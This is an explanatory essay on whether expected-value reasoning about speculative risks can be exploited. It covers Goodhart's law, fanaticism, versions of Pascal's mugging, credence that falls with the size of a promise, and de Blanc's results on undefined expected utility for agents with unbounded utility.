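# Can expected-value reasoning about speculative risks be exploited?

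## What is expected-value reasoning, and what would it mean to exploit it?

Expected-value reasoning is a method of choosing between options whose results are uncertain. For each option, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the option's expected value, then takes the option with the highest total. Economists, philosophers and some charitable funders use this method or close variants of it. Its weak point is the multiplication, because a large enough value can make up for almost any improbability. Someone who gets a very large number into the calculation can therefore determine which option wins, and an accidental error can do the same.

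In symbols, the expected value of an option $A$ is

$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,V(o)$$

where $V(o)$ is the value of an outcome $o$ and $P_A(o)$ is its probability if the chooser takes $A$. The probability is usually a credence, meaning how confident a person is of a claim in the light of their evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that nothing in the formula forces this reading. The same sum works with objective chances, or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, whatever the person happens to feel.

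Suppose a funder has $5.5 million and two proposals. One would buy bednets against malaria. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that nets save a life for about $5,500 on average, so the money should save about 1,000 people. The other proposal comes from a research group whose members say their work would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so that reduction is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. On these figures, the research has eight times the expected value of the nets, although it will almost certainly make no difference. The nets would have the higher expected value if the research lowered the risk by less than one in eight million.

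So far the funder has counted only people now alive. If the funder also counts a trillion future lives that extinction would prevent, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion is enough to match the nets. With $10^{20}$ future lives, a reduction of one in $10^{17}$ is enough. A funder who reasons like this has an unbounded scale of value, meaning there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. A bounded scale sets a limit. If no outcome can count for more than ten billion lives, a project with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of success can never beat the nets, however many people its backers say are at stake.

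Economists are familiar with the idea that each extra unit of money benefits its owner less than the last. The Stanford entry takes an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not, although the ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats for both. Expected *utility* theory, unlike expected value theory in the strict sense, accounts for this difference by letting the chooser transform value before multiplying it by probability. The transformed scale may have an upper limit even where value itself has none.

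One reason to maximise expected value is that gains and losses average out towards their expected values over many repeated choices, so a funder who makes hundreds of modest grants will probably do well by it. The method also puts unlike options on one scale, which a funder needs when choosing between bed nets and extinction research. A third reason is consistency. Mathematicians have proved "representation theorems", which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions (for example, that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) chooses as if maximising expected utility. These reasons don't fully cover the hard cases. Nobody can repeat the extinction gamble until the results average out, and the theorems support maximising expected utility without settling whether utility has an upper limit.

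The sizes of the values matter as well as their order, as an umbrella example in the Stanford entry shows. The chance of rain is 60%. If carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, then taking it has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving it now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The umbrella's owner can draw on their own experience of getting wet, but it is much less clear what a funder should use to decide whether extinction is a thousand or a billion times worse than some lesser disaster.

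### The number on the page

A project's expected value is the sum calculated from the credences that the evidence supports. People often use the term for the figure in an analyst's spreadsheet, but that figure is an estimate and can be wrong. If the analyst had typed one in ten million instead of one in a million, the extinction research would have been estimated at 800 lives and ranked below the nets. Expected value also differs from what the project will in fact achieve, which for the extinction research is probably nothing. A project that fails may still have been a good bet, so its outcome is a poor test of the estimate.

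Here, "true expected value" means the expected value that the evidence supports. This is what the funder cares about, and the written number is a measurable proxy for it. Most of the arguments about exploitation concern the gap between the two. Funders act on the written number. GiveWell breaks down its grant spending by estimated cost-effectiveness, leaving out some smaller grants for which it made no formal estimate. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, has planned its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations so that the last dollar is roughly as cost-effective as its own "funding bar", the minimum it requires of a grant.

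Even well-supported estimates change. Nets are among the best-studied programmes in charity, and GiveWell rates the evidence for them as exceptionally strong. Yet *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) cites earlier GiveWell figures for the same nets charity of $3,710 per young child's life, or $1,690 counting other health benefits. Some of the difference between those figures and $5,500 may reflect real changes in the world, and some reflects what the analysts chose to count. Still, a factor of two or three is small and would not change many decisions.

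A risk is speculative when nobody can estimate its probability from a record of past cases, so any estimate rests mainly on argument or judgement. The risk from malaria is not speculative, because the disease kills around 600,000 people a year and researchers can count deaths with and without nets. Existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, have no such record. A speculative risk could still turn out to be likely, and some very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, have probabilities that anyone can calculate.

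One way to take this seriously is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory, alongside infinite or unbounded value. Suppose the evidence about the extinction research only narrows the probability to between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. The expected number of lives saved is then between 8 and 80,000. The figure for the nets, 1,000, falls within that range, so the formula can't be used to rank the two options until somebody picks a single probability.

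### Goodhart's law

A proxy may describe something well and still fail once people use it to make choices. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern.

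Goodhart had monetary policy in mind. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks in the early 1970s tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and that the relationship then broke down worst for the measures they chose. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he calls the law a throwaway line. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that it concerns regularities that are genuine but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. An evaluator's estimates might have a good record from years when little money depended on them, but that record would be weak evidence of how accurate they will be once a lot of money does.

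Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which the link between goal and proxy can give way. They picture a regulator who cares about a goal $G$, can see only a proxy $M$, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold $c$. A funder with a funding bar fits the description well. In grant-making the four variants might look like this:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing high scores also chooses high errors. A funder who backs the top five of 200 proposals gets good projects and also lucky estimates.
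- **Extremal:** at extreme scores the relation that held among ordinary cases may no longer hold. A cost-per-life model built on health programmes returns a figure for extinction research, where its assumptions may fail.
- **Causal:** acting on the proxy can cut its tie to the goal. A funder notices that effective charities publish detailed impact reports, pays every grantee to publish one, and can no longer tell the charities apart by their reports.
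- **Adversarial:** other people with aims of their own respond to the proxy. Applicants learn that the funder multiplies by lives at stake, and they rewrite their proposals around bigger catastrophes.

These often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as the most basic because it affects every inexact measure. In their simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, and the problem arises even when the measurement is unbiased and everyone acts in good faith. How much it matters depends on how heavily the funder relies on the proxy. Using estimates to reject the worst half of 200 proposals is fairly safe, but using them to pick the single best one makes the result depend much more on the errors.

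### Fanaticism

Even if every number is right, expected-value reasoning can give advice that many people find hard to accept. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows this with a series of invented charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000. The series can continue down to a Charity Z, which has a probability of $10^{-26}$ of saving $10^{27}$ people. B, C and Z each save ten lives in expectation, so someone maximising expected lives saved must choose even Z over A and let the one person die.

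Philosophers call the general thesis fanaticism. Wilkinson's definition compares two gambles:

- $L_{\text{risky}}$: value $V$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise value 0.
- $L_{\text{safe}}$: value $v$ for certain.

Fanaticism holds that for every probability $\varepsilon$ above zero and every finite value $v$, some finite value $V$ is large enough that a gamble with probability $\varepsilon$ of $V$, and otherwise 0, is better than getting $v$ for certain. The value 0 is only a baseline, so an outcome with that value might contain a great many happy lives, as long as the differences in value between the outcomes keep the right proportions.

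An expected-value maximiser with an unbounded scale of value has to accept fanaticism. The risky gamble is worth $\varepsilon V$, so it is better than a certain $v$ whenever $V$ is greater than $v/\varepsilon$. For example, a one in $10^{20}$ chance of saving more than $10^{23}$ lives is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If value has a ceiling $B$, the thesis fails, because no permitted $V$ is large enough when the probability is below $v/B$. Wilkinson defends fanaticism from premises weaker than expected value theory, so whether a reasonable person can avoid it depends partly on whether his argument succeeds.

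The definition concerns prizes, but the funder in the example is worried about a disaster. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also states a version for bad outcomes: for any bad outcome, there is a tiny chance of some extreme disaster that is worse. On that view, the funder should accept the certain loss of 1,000 lives to remove a one-in-$10^{20}$ chance of a large enough catastrophe. A fanatic with accurate credences who backs long shots will nearly always lose, but they are not being exploited, because they know this and are getting the gambles they prefer.

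### Three routes to exploitation

Expected-value reasoning becomes exploitable when a decision depends on the size of a number that the evidence doesn't justify, or when someone can set that number at will and profit from it. In the case known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger offers no evidence but promises a payoff so large that it outweighs the victim's disbelief, and the victim hands over money. Choosing among honest estimates can also mislead, because the highest of 200 is likely to be too high, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Incentives can inflate estimates too. If grants go to the applicants with the largest estimates, generous estimators get funded and cautious ones don't, so the figures rise over time.

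The stranger and the applicants gain from their claims, but the optimizer's curse can occur without anyone gaining from it. A funder could employ only scrupulous analysts, pay them the same whatever they found, and still have an inflated estimate at the top of its list. "Exploited" is therefore a slightly odd word for the curse, but the damage is of the same kind, and rules against lying don't prevent it.

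With selection and incentives, the problem is that the estimate differs from the true expected value. A funder who could correct the estimate would have no further problem of this sort. Pascal's mugging is harder to classify. The victim may have assigned too high a probability to the mugger's claim, which would be the same kind of error. But the probability may be exactly what the evidence supports and the arithmetic may be correct, with the payment still following because the scale of value has no upper limit. In that case, better estimates would not prevent the payment, and the victim would have to give up either the unbounded scale or the rule of maximising expected value.

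## How can a bare claim extract payment from someone who maximises expected value?

The problem gets its name from Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so $3\uparrow 3$ is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels tall, each the exponent of the one below. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation. The resulting number has too many digits for anyone to write out, but arrow notation expresses it in six characters.

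The short name matters because a reasoner might assign probabilities according to simplicity. Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations are more likely, and one mathematical version of it, Solomonoff induction, measures simplicity by the length of a computer program. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is $K$ bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior probability of roughly $2^{-K}$. If adding an arrow takes ten more bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims can go from 7.6 trillion to that tower of threes. Yudkowsky grants that "magic powers" is a complicated hypothesis and so extremely improbable. But the number of victims is so large that it hardly changes when multiplied by a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and a 1.

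Yudkowsky was thinking of an artificial intelligence. A person would dismiss the stranger, but a machine that strictly maximised expected value would act on the calculation. Yudkowsky had no solution, and wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay.

The best-known version, Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal maximises expected utility, counts two happy days as twice as good as one, and sets no upper limit on the total. The mugger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion ($10^{-15}$), and the probability that he has them and will also keep any promise he makes is $10^{-16}$.

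Only then does the mugger make his offer. The wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, and in return the mugger promises $10^{18}$ happy days. The expected value of the promise is

$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} = 100$$

so Pascal expects to come out 99 days ahead. He admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics, and he hands over the wallet.

More generally, let $c$ be the value of what the victim gives up, $V$ the payoff that the mugger promises, and $p$ the victim's credence that the payoff will follow if they pay. The condition for paying is the one that commits an expected-value maximiser to fanaticism, with the wallet as the certain good:

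$$V > \frac{c}{p}$$

For any $p$ above zero, $c/p$ is finite, so the mugger can name a larger number. If Pascal had been far more sceptical and set $p$ at $10^{-30}$, the mugger could have added 14 zeros to the promise, making it $10^{32}$ days, and its expected value would still have been 100.

The mugger can also make larger demands. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern.net, points out that he could demand that his victim spread a new cult or help bomb some buildings. If he wanted 20,000 days of Pascal's life instead of one day's worth of money, he would have to promise more than $2 \times 10^{20}$ days.

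The inequality applies to threats too, with $V$ as the harm that refusing would bring. But *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a commitment to ignore all blackmail would protect the victim from Yudkowsky's stranger but not from Bostrom's.

### The order of moves

Pascal states his credence before he knows what the mugger will promise. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In the mugging, Pascal names $n$ by stating a credence of $1/n$, and the mugger then names the payoff, $m$. If the wallet is worth 1, the mugger wins whenever the expected payoff, $m/n$, is greater than 1, which happens whenever $m$ is greater than $n$.

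The obvious defence is for Pascal to refuse to give any odds until he has heard the mugger's offer, as he does in Hiller and Hasan's rewritten dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). His credence, $p(V)$, can then depend on the size of the promise, $V$. He is safe from every possible promise only if $p(V) \times V$ never exceeds $c$, so his credence has to stay at or below $c/V$ however large $V$ gets.

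Someone who finds larger promises less likely can still be exploited. Suppose two people each have a credence of $10^{-14}$ that a stranger will deliver $10^{10}$ happy days. The first person's credence falls with the square root of the promise, so a promise 100 times larger seems ten times less likely. The second person's credence falls in proportion to the promise, so the same increase makes it seem 100 times less likely.

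| Days promised | First person's credence | Expected days | Second person's credence | Expected days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{10}$ | $10^{-14}$ | 0.0001 | $10^{-14}$ | 0.0001 |
| $10^{18}$ | $10^{-18}$ | 1 | $10^{-22}$ | 0.0001 |
| $10^{20}$ | $10^{-19}$ | 10 | $10^{-24}$ | 0.0001 |
| $10^{24}$ | $10^{-21}$ | 1,000 | $10^{-28}$ | 0.0001 |

The first person will give up a wallet worth one day for any promise above $10^{18}$ days, and the second will never give it up. Proportional scepticism protects only someone who starts from a low enough credence. If the second person's expected value were fixed at 2 days instead of 0.0001, they would accept every offer. When credence falls faster than $1/V$, the expected value shrinks towards zero as the promise grows, so exaggeration eventually works against the mugger.

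Bostrom's Pascal rightly starts by treating larger promises as less likely to be kept. He gives the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of bringing him 100 livres, and a much lower chance of bringing 20,000, because he doubts that the man has so much money. As Baumann notes, the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning but switches from money to magic. A larger sum requires a richer mugger, but someone who can grant any finite amount of happiness can grant $10^{18}$ days of it as easily as ten. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* defends Bostrom's version on the ground that Pascal doubts whether the magic exists, and the amount promised has little bearing on that.

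The mugger's question also contains a logical trap. A man who would keep *any* promise would keep a promise of $10^{18}$ days, so when Pascal gives the general claim a probability of $10^{-16}$, he commits himself, for the moment, to at least $10^{-16}$ for each particular promise. He may still lower the figure when he hears the offer, because a gigantic number might itself be a sign of a confidence trick. But to be safe, he would have to lower it at least as fast as the promised number grows, and it is disputed whether he could justify that.

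### Finite stakes and repeated payments

The mugging takes its name from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite cost. Critics can object to the infinity. Half of infinity, or even a billionth of it, is still infinity, so a life of devotion has no higher expected value than a slim chance of converting on one's deathbed. There are also many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Yudkowsky remarks that it is easy to argue that such rewards cancel out when they are all infinite.

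These objections don't easily apply to the mugging. Just before he pays, Bostrom's Pascal admits to having doubts about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that "my powers are strictly finite". The comparison is between two finite numbers, 100 and 1. Anyone who excludes infinite values from the calculation is still vulnerable if they set no upper limit on finite ones.

Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St Petersburg game, another old puzzle. In that game, a player tosses a coin until it comes up tails and wins $2^n$ roubles for $n$ heads. Each possible number of heads adds half a rouble to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A sensible player can refuse because no casino has enough money to pay the largest prizes. In their dialogue, the player saw a coin and some stacks of cash, while the mugger offers only a claim and could leave his offer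 open for the rest of Pascal's life.

The mugger can also come back the next day. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people who reason as he does, and that he will soon lose another wallet. Pascal is delighted, since each mugging gives him a further surplus of expected utility. He may keep paying even if the promised happiness fails to arrive. He would then have good reason to trust that mugger less, but the mugger could make up for the lower credence by promising more.

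If Pascal paid once a day for 50 years, he would hand over about 18,250 wallets. At a credence of $10^{-16}$ each time, the chance that even one mugger kept his word would be less than one in 500 billion. He could never pay often enough for the results to average out. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares this to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave a person worse off. It isn't strictly a money pump, because Pascal is only *almost* certain to lose and keeps a tiny chance of a huge reward.

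### A mugging with published figures

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) runs the mugging without a fantastic story. It replaces the Seventh Dimension, which nobody has a reason to believe in, with estimates from the literature on humanity's long-term future. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and hands him some extracts to read. According to these, the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people are alive at any one time and each lives for about a century, $10^{16}$ people could still be born.

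The stranger then says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a billion. The stranger adds that the brewery behind the pub's ale also develops vaccines, that only its vaccine could be ready in time, and that it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal's credence in this second part, supposing that the first is true, is one in a million. The expected number of lives saved by buying the pint is

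$$10^{-9} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{16} = 10$$

Pascal objects that humanity might survive this plague and die out later anyway. He puts the chance of that at 99%, so the stranger divides the result by 100. Dividing by 100 is too generous to Pascal, because many people might live between the plague and the later catastrophe, but it still leaves a tenth of a life. A life is about 20,000 days, so the pint is worth 2,000 days (Balfour's manuscript mistakenly has 200), and Pascal buys it.

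The stranger in the pub can't raise the stakes at will as Bostrom's mugger can, because his figure of $10^{16}$ lives comes from published work. Pascal could therefore keep his money if he were sceptical enough. At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life, £2 given to a malaria charity would save roughly one two-thousandth of a life. The charity would be the better use of the money only if Pascal's credence in the whole story were below about one in 20 quintillion, or one in 200 quadrillion once he allows for later extinction. His actual credence is one in a quadrillion, which is above both thresholds, so giving the stranger the £2 has the higher expected value.

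Balfour calls such credences realistic, but Pascal introduces the second with "Oh, I don't know", and it is hard to see what in his experience would help him choose between one in a quadrillion and one in 20 quintillion. In Bostrom's case, as Russell's Arnauld observes, the deal is good at a probability of $10^{-16}$ and bad at $10^{-19}$. The published figures make the estimated size of the future look credible, but they don't support the probability by which it is multiplied.

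### Do the remote possibilities cancel?

In the second half of the dialogue, the stranger warns Pascal that from now on he will face a mugging at every waking moment, even without a mugger, because almost anything he does might make extinction slightly more or less likely. Suppose he is choosing between two shops, and the road to one passes an important diplomatic building. The stranger tells him to use the other shop, because he might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a treaty that would reduce the threat of nuclear war.

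Pascal replies with a story of his own. The shop near the diplomats has calming blue packaging, while its rival's is a fierce orange. If he helps the blue shop stay in business, some future leader might shop there, feel calmer and avoid a rash decision. His cancellation reply is that, since he could invent such stories about any choice, he should treat the remote risks as equal and pick the shop that suits him. The stranger agrees that both sides have stories but denies that they are equally plausible, and even the smallest difference in probability is enough to decide the choice.

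Ten minutes of shopping time is about one part in three million of a 20,000-day life. With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, a difference in extinction risk of one part in $3 \times 10^{22}$ would outweigh those ten minutes. Pascal would have to watch for such differences constantly, and the stranger adds that Pascal might even have to commit murder if doing so had the highest expected utility. Pascal could escape these demands if he stopped maximising expected utility, which the stranger suggests and then passes off as a joke.

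Cancellation has a better defence than the one Pascal gives. The two shops surely don't carry exactly the same risk, but expected value depends on credences, which can be equal even when the underlying chances differ. A person who knows that a coin is biased, but has no idea which way, can reasonably treat heads and tails as equally likely. If Pascal's evidence about the shops is just as balanced, the remote risks cancel in his calculation, however much they really differ. If the evidence supports only a range of possible differences, some on each side of zero, expected value doesn't determine which shop he should choose. But Pascal does have some evidence, and if he finds the crash with the envoy even slightly more plausible than the effect of the packaging, the risks no longer cancel.

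Hiller and Hasan apply cancellation to Bostrom's mugger, calling this the "many muggers" response after the many-gods objection to the wager. Someone else in the alley might give Pascal $10^{18}$ happy days for refusing to pay. They argue that Pascal never thought of that possibility because the mugger drew his attention only to the strange things that might follow from paying, and not to those that might follow from keeping his wallet. They don't think he should ignore all small probabilities. A needless car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better, so the risk still counts. They think at least some of Balfour's risks do cancel out, and they reject his conclusion, but they leave their full reasons for another occasion.

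How good does the match have to be? Let $q$ be Pascal's credence that he would receive the same reward if he refused. Paying is then the better option only if

$$(p - q)V > c$$

With $p$ at $10^{-16}$ and a promise of $10^{18}$ days, Pascal can keep his wallet as long as $q$ is no more than 1% below $p$. If the mugger raises his promise to $10^{20}$ days and neither credence changes, Pascal can keep it only if $q$ is no more than 0.01% below $p$. If $p$ exceeds $q$ by any fixed amount, the mugger can exploit the difference with a large enough promise.

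The most natural reason to think that $p$ is higher is that the mugger said so. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing the five dollars should make the deaths more likely rather than less, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need ten livres, so the request is much more likely to come from someone without such powers, and hearing it should make Pascal less confident that the mugger has them.

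That seems right about whether the mugger has powers, but Pascal also needs a view about how the mugger would use them. Someone with real powers who has just offered a reward for the wallet seems more likely to reward payment than refusal. For paying and refusing to have equal expected value, other possible benefactors in the alley would have to favour refusal by enough to offset this, and Pascal knows nothing about them. Hiller and Hasan take his ignorance as grounds for treating the two options as equal. But if the promised reward has no upper limit, even a very weak reason to favour one option would upset that equality.

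## Should larger claims be believed less, and by how much?

If the remote possibilities don't cancel, Pascal can still try to protect himself by believing larger promises less. A single formula covers the square-root and the proportional scepticism in the earlier table, and everything shallower or steeper. Let his credence in a promise of $V$ happy days be

$$p(V) = \frac{k}{V^a}$$

Here $k$ is his credence in a promise of a single day, and $a$ sets how steeply his credence falls as the promised number of days grows. The expected value of the promise is $V \times p(V)$, or $kV^{1-a}$ days.

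When $a$ is below 1, the expected value grows with the size of the promise, and the mugger wins by promising more than $(c/k)^{1/(1-a)}$ days, where $c$ is the value of the wallet. For the first person in the earlier table, $a$ is 0.5, $k$ is one in a billion and the threshold is $10^{18}$ days. The threshold would be $10^{90}$ days if $a$ were 0.9, and $10^{900}$ if it were 0.99. Nearly proportional scepticism therefore raises the threshold greatly, but the mugger can still exceed it, because writing $10^{901}$ is almost as easy as writing $10^{19}$.

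When $a$ is exactly 1, every promise has an expected value of $k$ days, and when $a$ is above 1, larger promises are worth less. At $a = 2$, a promise of a million days has a millionth of the expected value of a promise of one day, so a mugger who knew the victim reasoned this way would promise as little as possible.

### Does credence fall fast enough?

In a reply published in the same issue of *Analysis* as Bostrom's dialogue, Baumann objects that Pascal should not assign the same probability to every offer, because the mugger is less likely to deliver a larger payoff. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he supports this only by calling it "extremely implausible" that the probability is independent of the payoff. A later post, *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, makes the same objection in logical notation.

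Both are right that the mugger can't assume a constant credence. But a falling credence only means that $a$ is above zero, and Pascal needs it to be at least 1. If $a$ were 0.5, he would still lose his wallet even if he accepted all of Baumann's objection, although the mugger might need a few attempts to find a large enough number.

For money, there is a good argument that credence falls fast enough to offset the size of the promise. Let $m$ be the amount that Pascal expects a stranger to bring him, averaged over all the possibilities. By Markov's inequality, the chance of receiving at least $V$ cannot exceed $m/V$, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above $m$. If Pascal expects one livre on average, the chance of receiving 20,000 is at most one in 20,000. A promise of 20,000 livres is then worth at most one livre to him, which is less than the ten livres in his wallet.

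The argument works only if the average is finite. That is a reasonable assumption for money, since the world contains a limited amount of it, but not for unlimited magic. With magic, the problem raised by the mugger's question returns. Pascal is safe only if his credence that this man would keep every promise is exactly zero or falls when he hears the offer. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger asks whether anything possible should have a probability of zero, and Pascal has no answer.

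The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* takes it as obvious that refusing to pay Pascal's mugger is rational, and calls the "dogmatic" view the most promising way to justify refusing. On this view, one is extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken, and certain of it if he claims infinite powers. The post concedes that someone whose credence falls as the stakes rise might still take some long-shot gambles.

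### What counts as one claim?

Someone can exploit a rule that gives larger claims less credence by dividing a large claim into small ones. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who asks for a penny instead of $20 and mentions that he will ask another 1,999 times. Suppose the victim's credence in a promise of $V$ dollars is $0.1/V^2$. A promise of $1 in return for a penny has one chance in ten of being kept, so it is worth ten cents and the victim accepts. A promise of $2,000 in return for $20 has one chance in 40 million, so it is worth a two-hundredth of a cent and the victim refuses, although 2,000 of the small deals add up to the large one.

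The essay uses this to argue that scepticism should be exactly proportional, on the mistaken ground that the victim would then treat both deals alike. With a credence of $0.1/V$, either promise is worth ten cents to him, so he still accepts the small one at a penny and refuses the large one at $20. His mistake is to treat the small promises as unrelated. If the man will keep either all of them or none, he is as likely to pay the first dollar as to pay all 2,000. A victim who knows the whole series is coming should therefore ask how likely the man is to hand over $2,000.

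Hiller and Hasan's mugger uses a grander version of this trick. Their Pascal offers the formula

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{10^6 \times (x + 1{,}000)}$$

for a promise of $x$ days, which keeps every promise below a millionth of a day in expected value. He also guesses, before hearing the promise, that the chance of the mugger naming $x$ days is $1/2^x$. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for $2^x$ colleagues to promise Pascal $x$ days each. The number of colleagues cancels the $1/2^x$, and the sum over all the possible promises grows without limit. Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to reflect his doubts about the Boss, but a sum that grows without limit still does so after any such division.

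Pascal next tries a steeper formula with $2^x$ in the denominator. It works, but the mugger objects that it is ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for it is wanting to keep his wallet. He gives in too easily, because the gang is offering $x \times 2^x$ days in all, and applying his original formula to that total would again have made the offer worth less than a millionth of a day. He would still need to justify the original formula, though, which he hasn't done.

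### Simplicity is not enough

Pascal might look for that reason in Occam's razor, which assigns a hypothesis $K$ bits long a prior of roughly $2^{-K}$. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Pascal's Muggle* that whether this protects him depends on how large the mugger's number is.

Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol lives, or $10^{100}$. A full description of his home universe, its physics and his reasons for making the offer might well take more than 332 bits, and $2^{-332}$ is about $10^{-100}$, so the expected number of lives saved could be small. Now he offers to save a googolplex, or $10^{10^{100}}$. The description is hardly longer than before, because that number takes only a few symbols to write. To keep the expected number of lives small, the description would have to be about a googol bits long, which is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$).

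Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's mugger chose too small a number. He would give a random person less than one chance in $10^{18}$ of having the powers the mugger claims, so a promise of $10^{18}$ days would not persuade him. He thinks a number can outweigh a claim's low probability under a simplicity prior only if it comes from at least two rounds of exponentiation.

The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 doesn't force credence to fall fast enough to offset the size of every payoff. Because the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$ has no finite total, the probability of a payoff of exactly $N$ can't stay above $1/N$ for every large $N$, but it can for a few special values. Most numbers near a googolplex have no short description, so a simplicity prior makes them improbable enough to offset their size. The googolplex itself does have a short description, which gives it a far higher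 prior than its neighbours, and the mugger can choose numbers like it.

### A sum with no answer

An ordinary action might have vast consequences even when no mugger is present, as the stranger in Balfour's pub warned. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc proved that such possibilities make expected utility undefined for a certain kind of agent.

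He models the world as a machine that takes in a number, the agent's action, and returns another number, the result. The agent has tried finitely many actions and is considering a new one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express and that fits the results so far.
- A program could calculate a positive floor under each of those probabilities.
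- Utility has no limit, and its size is always at least that of some other unlimited quantity that a program could calculate.

The expected utility of the new action is therefore undefined. It is a sum of terms, each a probability multiplied by a utility, and the running total never settles on a value, however many terms the agent adds.

For the proof, let $B(n)$ be the largest output that any of the first $n$ programs produces when given the new action, ignoring programs that never finish. $B(n)$ grows so fast that no program can calculate a quantity that stays above it from some point on. If one could, a slightly modified version of that program, at position $n$ in the list, would output a number larger than $B(n)$, which contradicts the definition of $B$.

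De Blanc then builds a series of hypotheses that match all the past results and assign the new action a utility of at least $B(n)$. Because of the floor, a program can calculate an upper limit on each hypothesis's improbability (one divided by its probability), so $B(n)$ exceeds that limit for infinitely many $n$. Infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum therefore have a size of at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

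An undefined expected utility is worse for the agent than a mugging, because it leaves the agent with no basis for preferring any action, including keeping its money or handing it over. Yudkowsky contrasts this with forecasting, where the same prior works well because no hypothesis can assign an observation a probability above 1, so increasingly unlikely hypotheses contribute less and less to the forecast.

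To escape the theorem, the prior has to fall with the *payoff*. A prior of that kind can escape because it has no calculable floor. To find one, a program would have to work out in advance how large a payoff every other program leads to and whether each one ever finishes. A harsher simplicity penalty doesn't help. If the prior fell as $2^{-2^L}$ with the length $L$ of a program, instead of as $2^{-L}$, a program could still calculate the floor and the theorem would still apply.

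*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), also by de Blanc, extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and chooses among policies. If utility has no upper or lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc himself doubts. The assumption is like supposing that people care about their perception of their family and not about their family.

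He writes that the agent could avoid this problem by considering fewer hypotheses, or by having a utility function that depends on something besides perceptions. An unbounded utility function may also have finite expected values if no program can calculate it. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest choice, since its expected values always converge.

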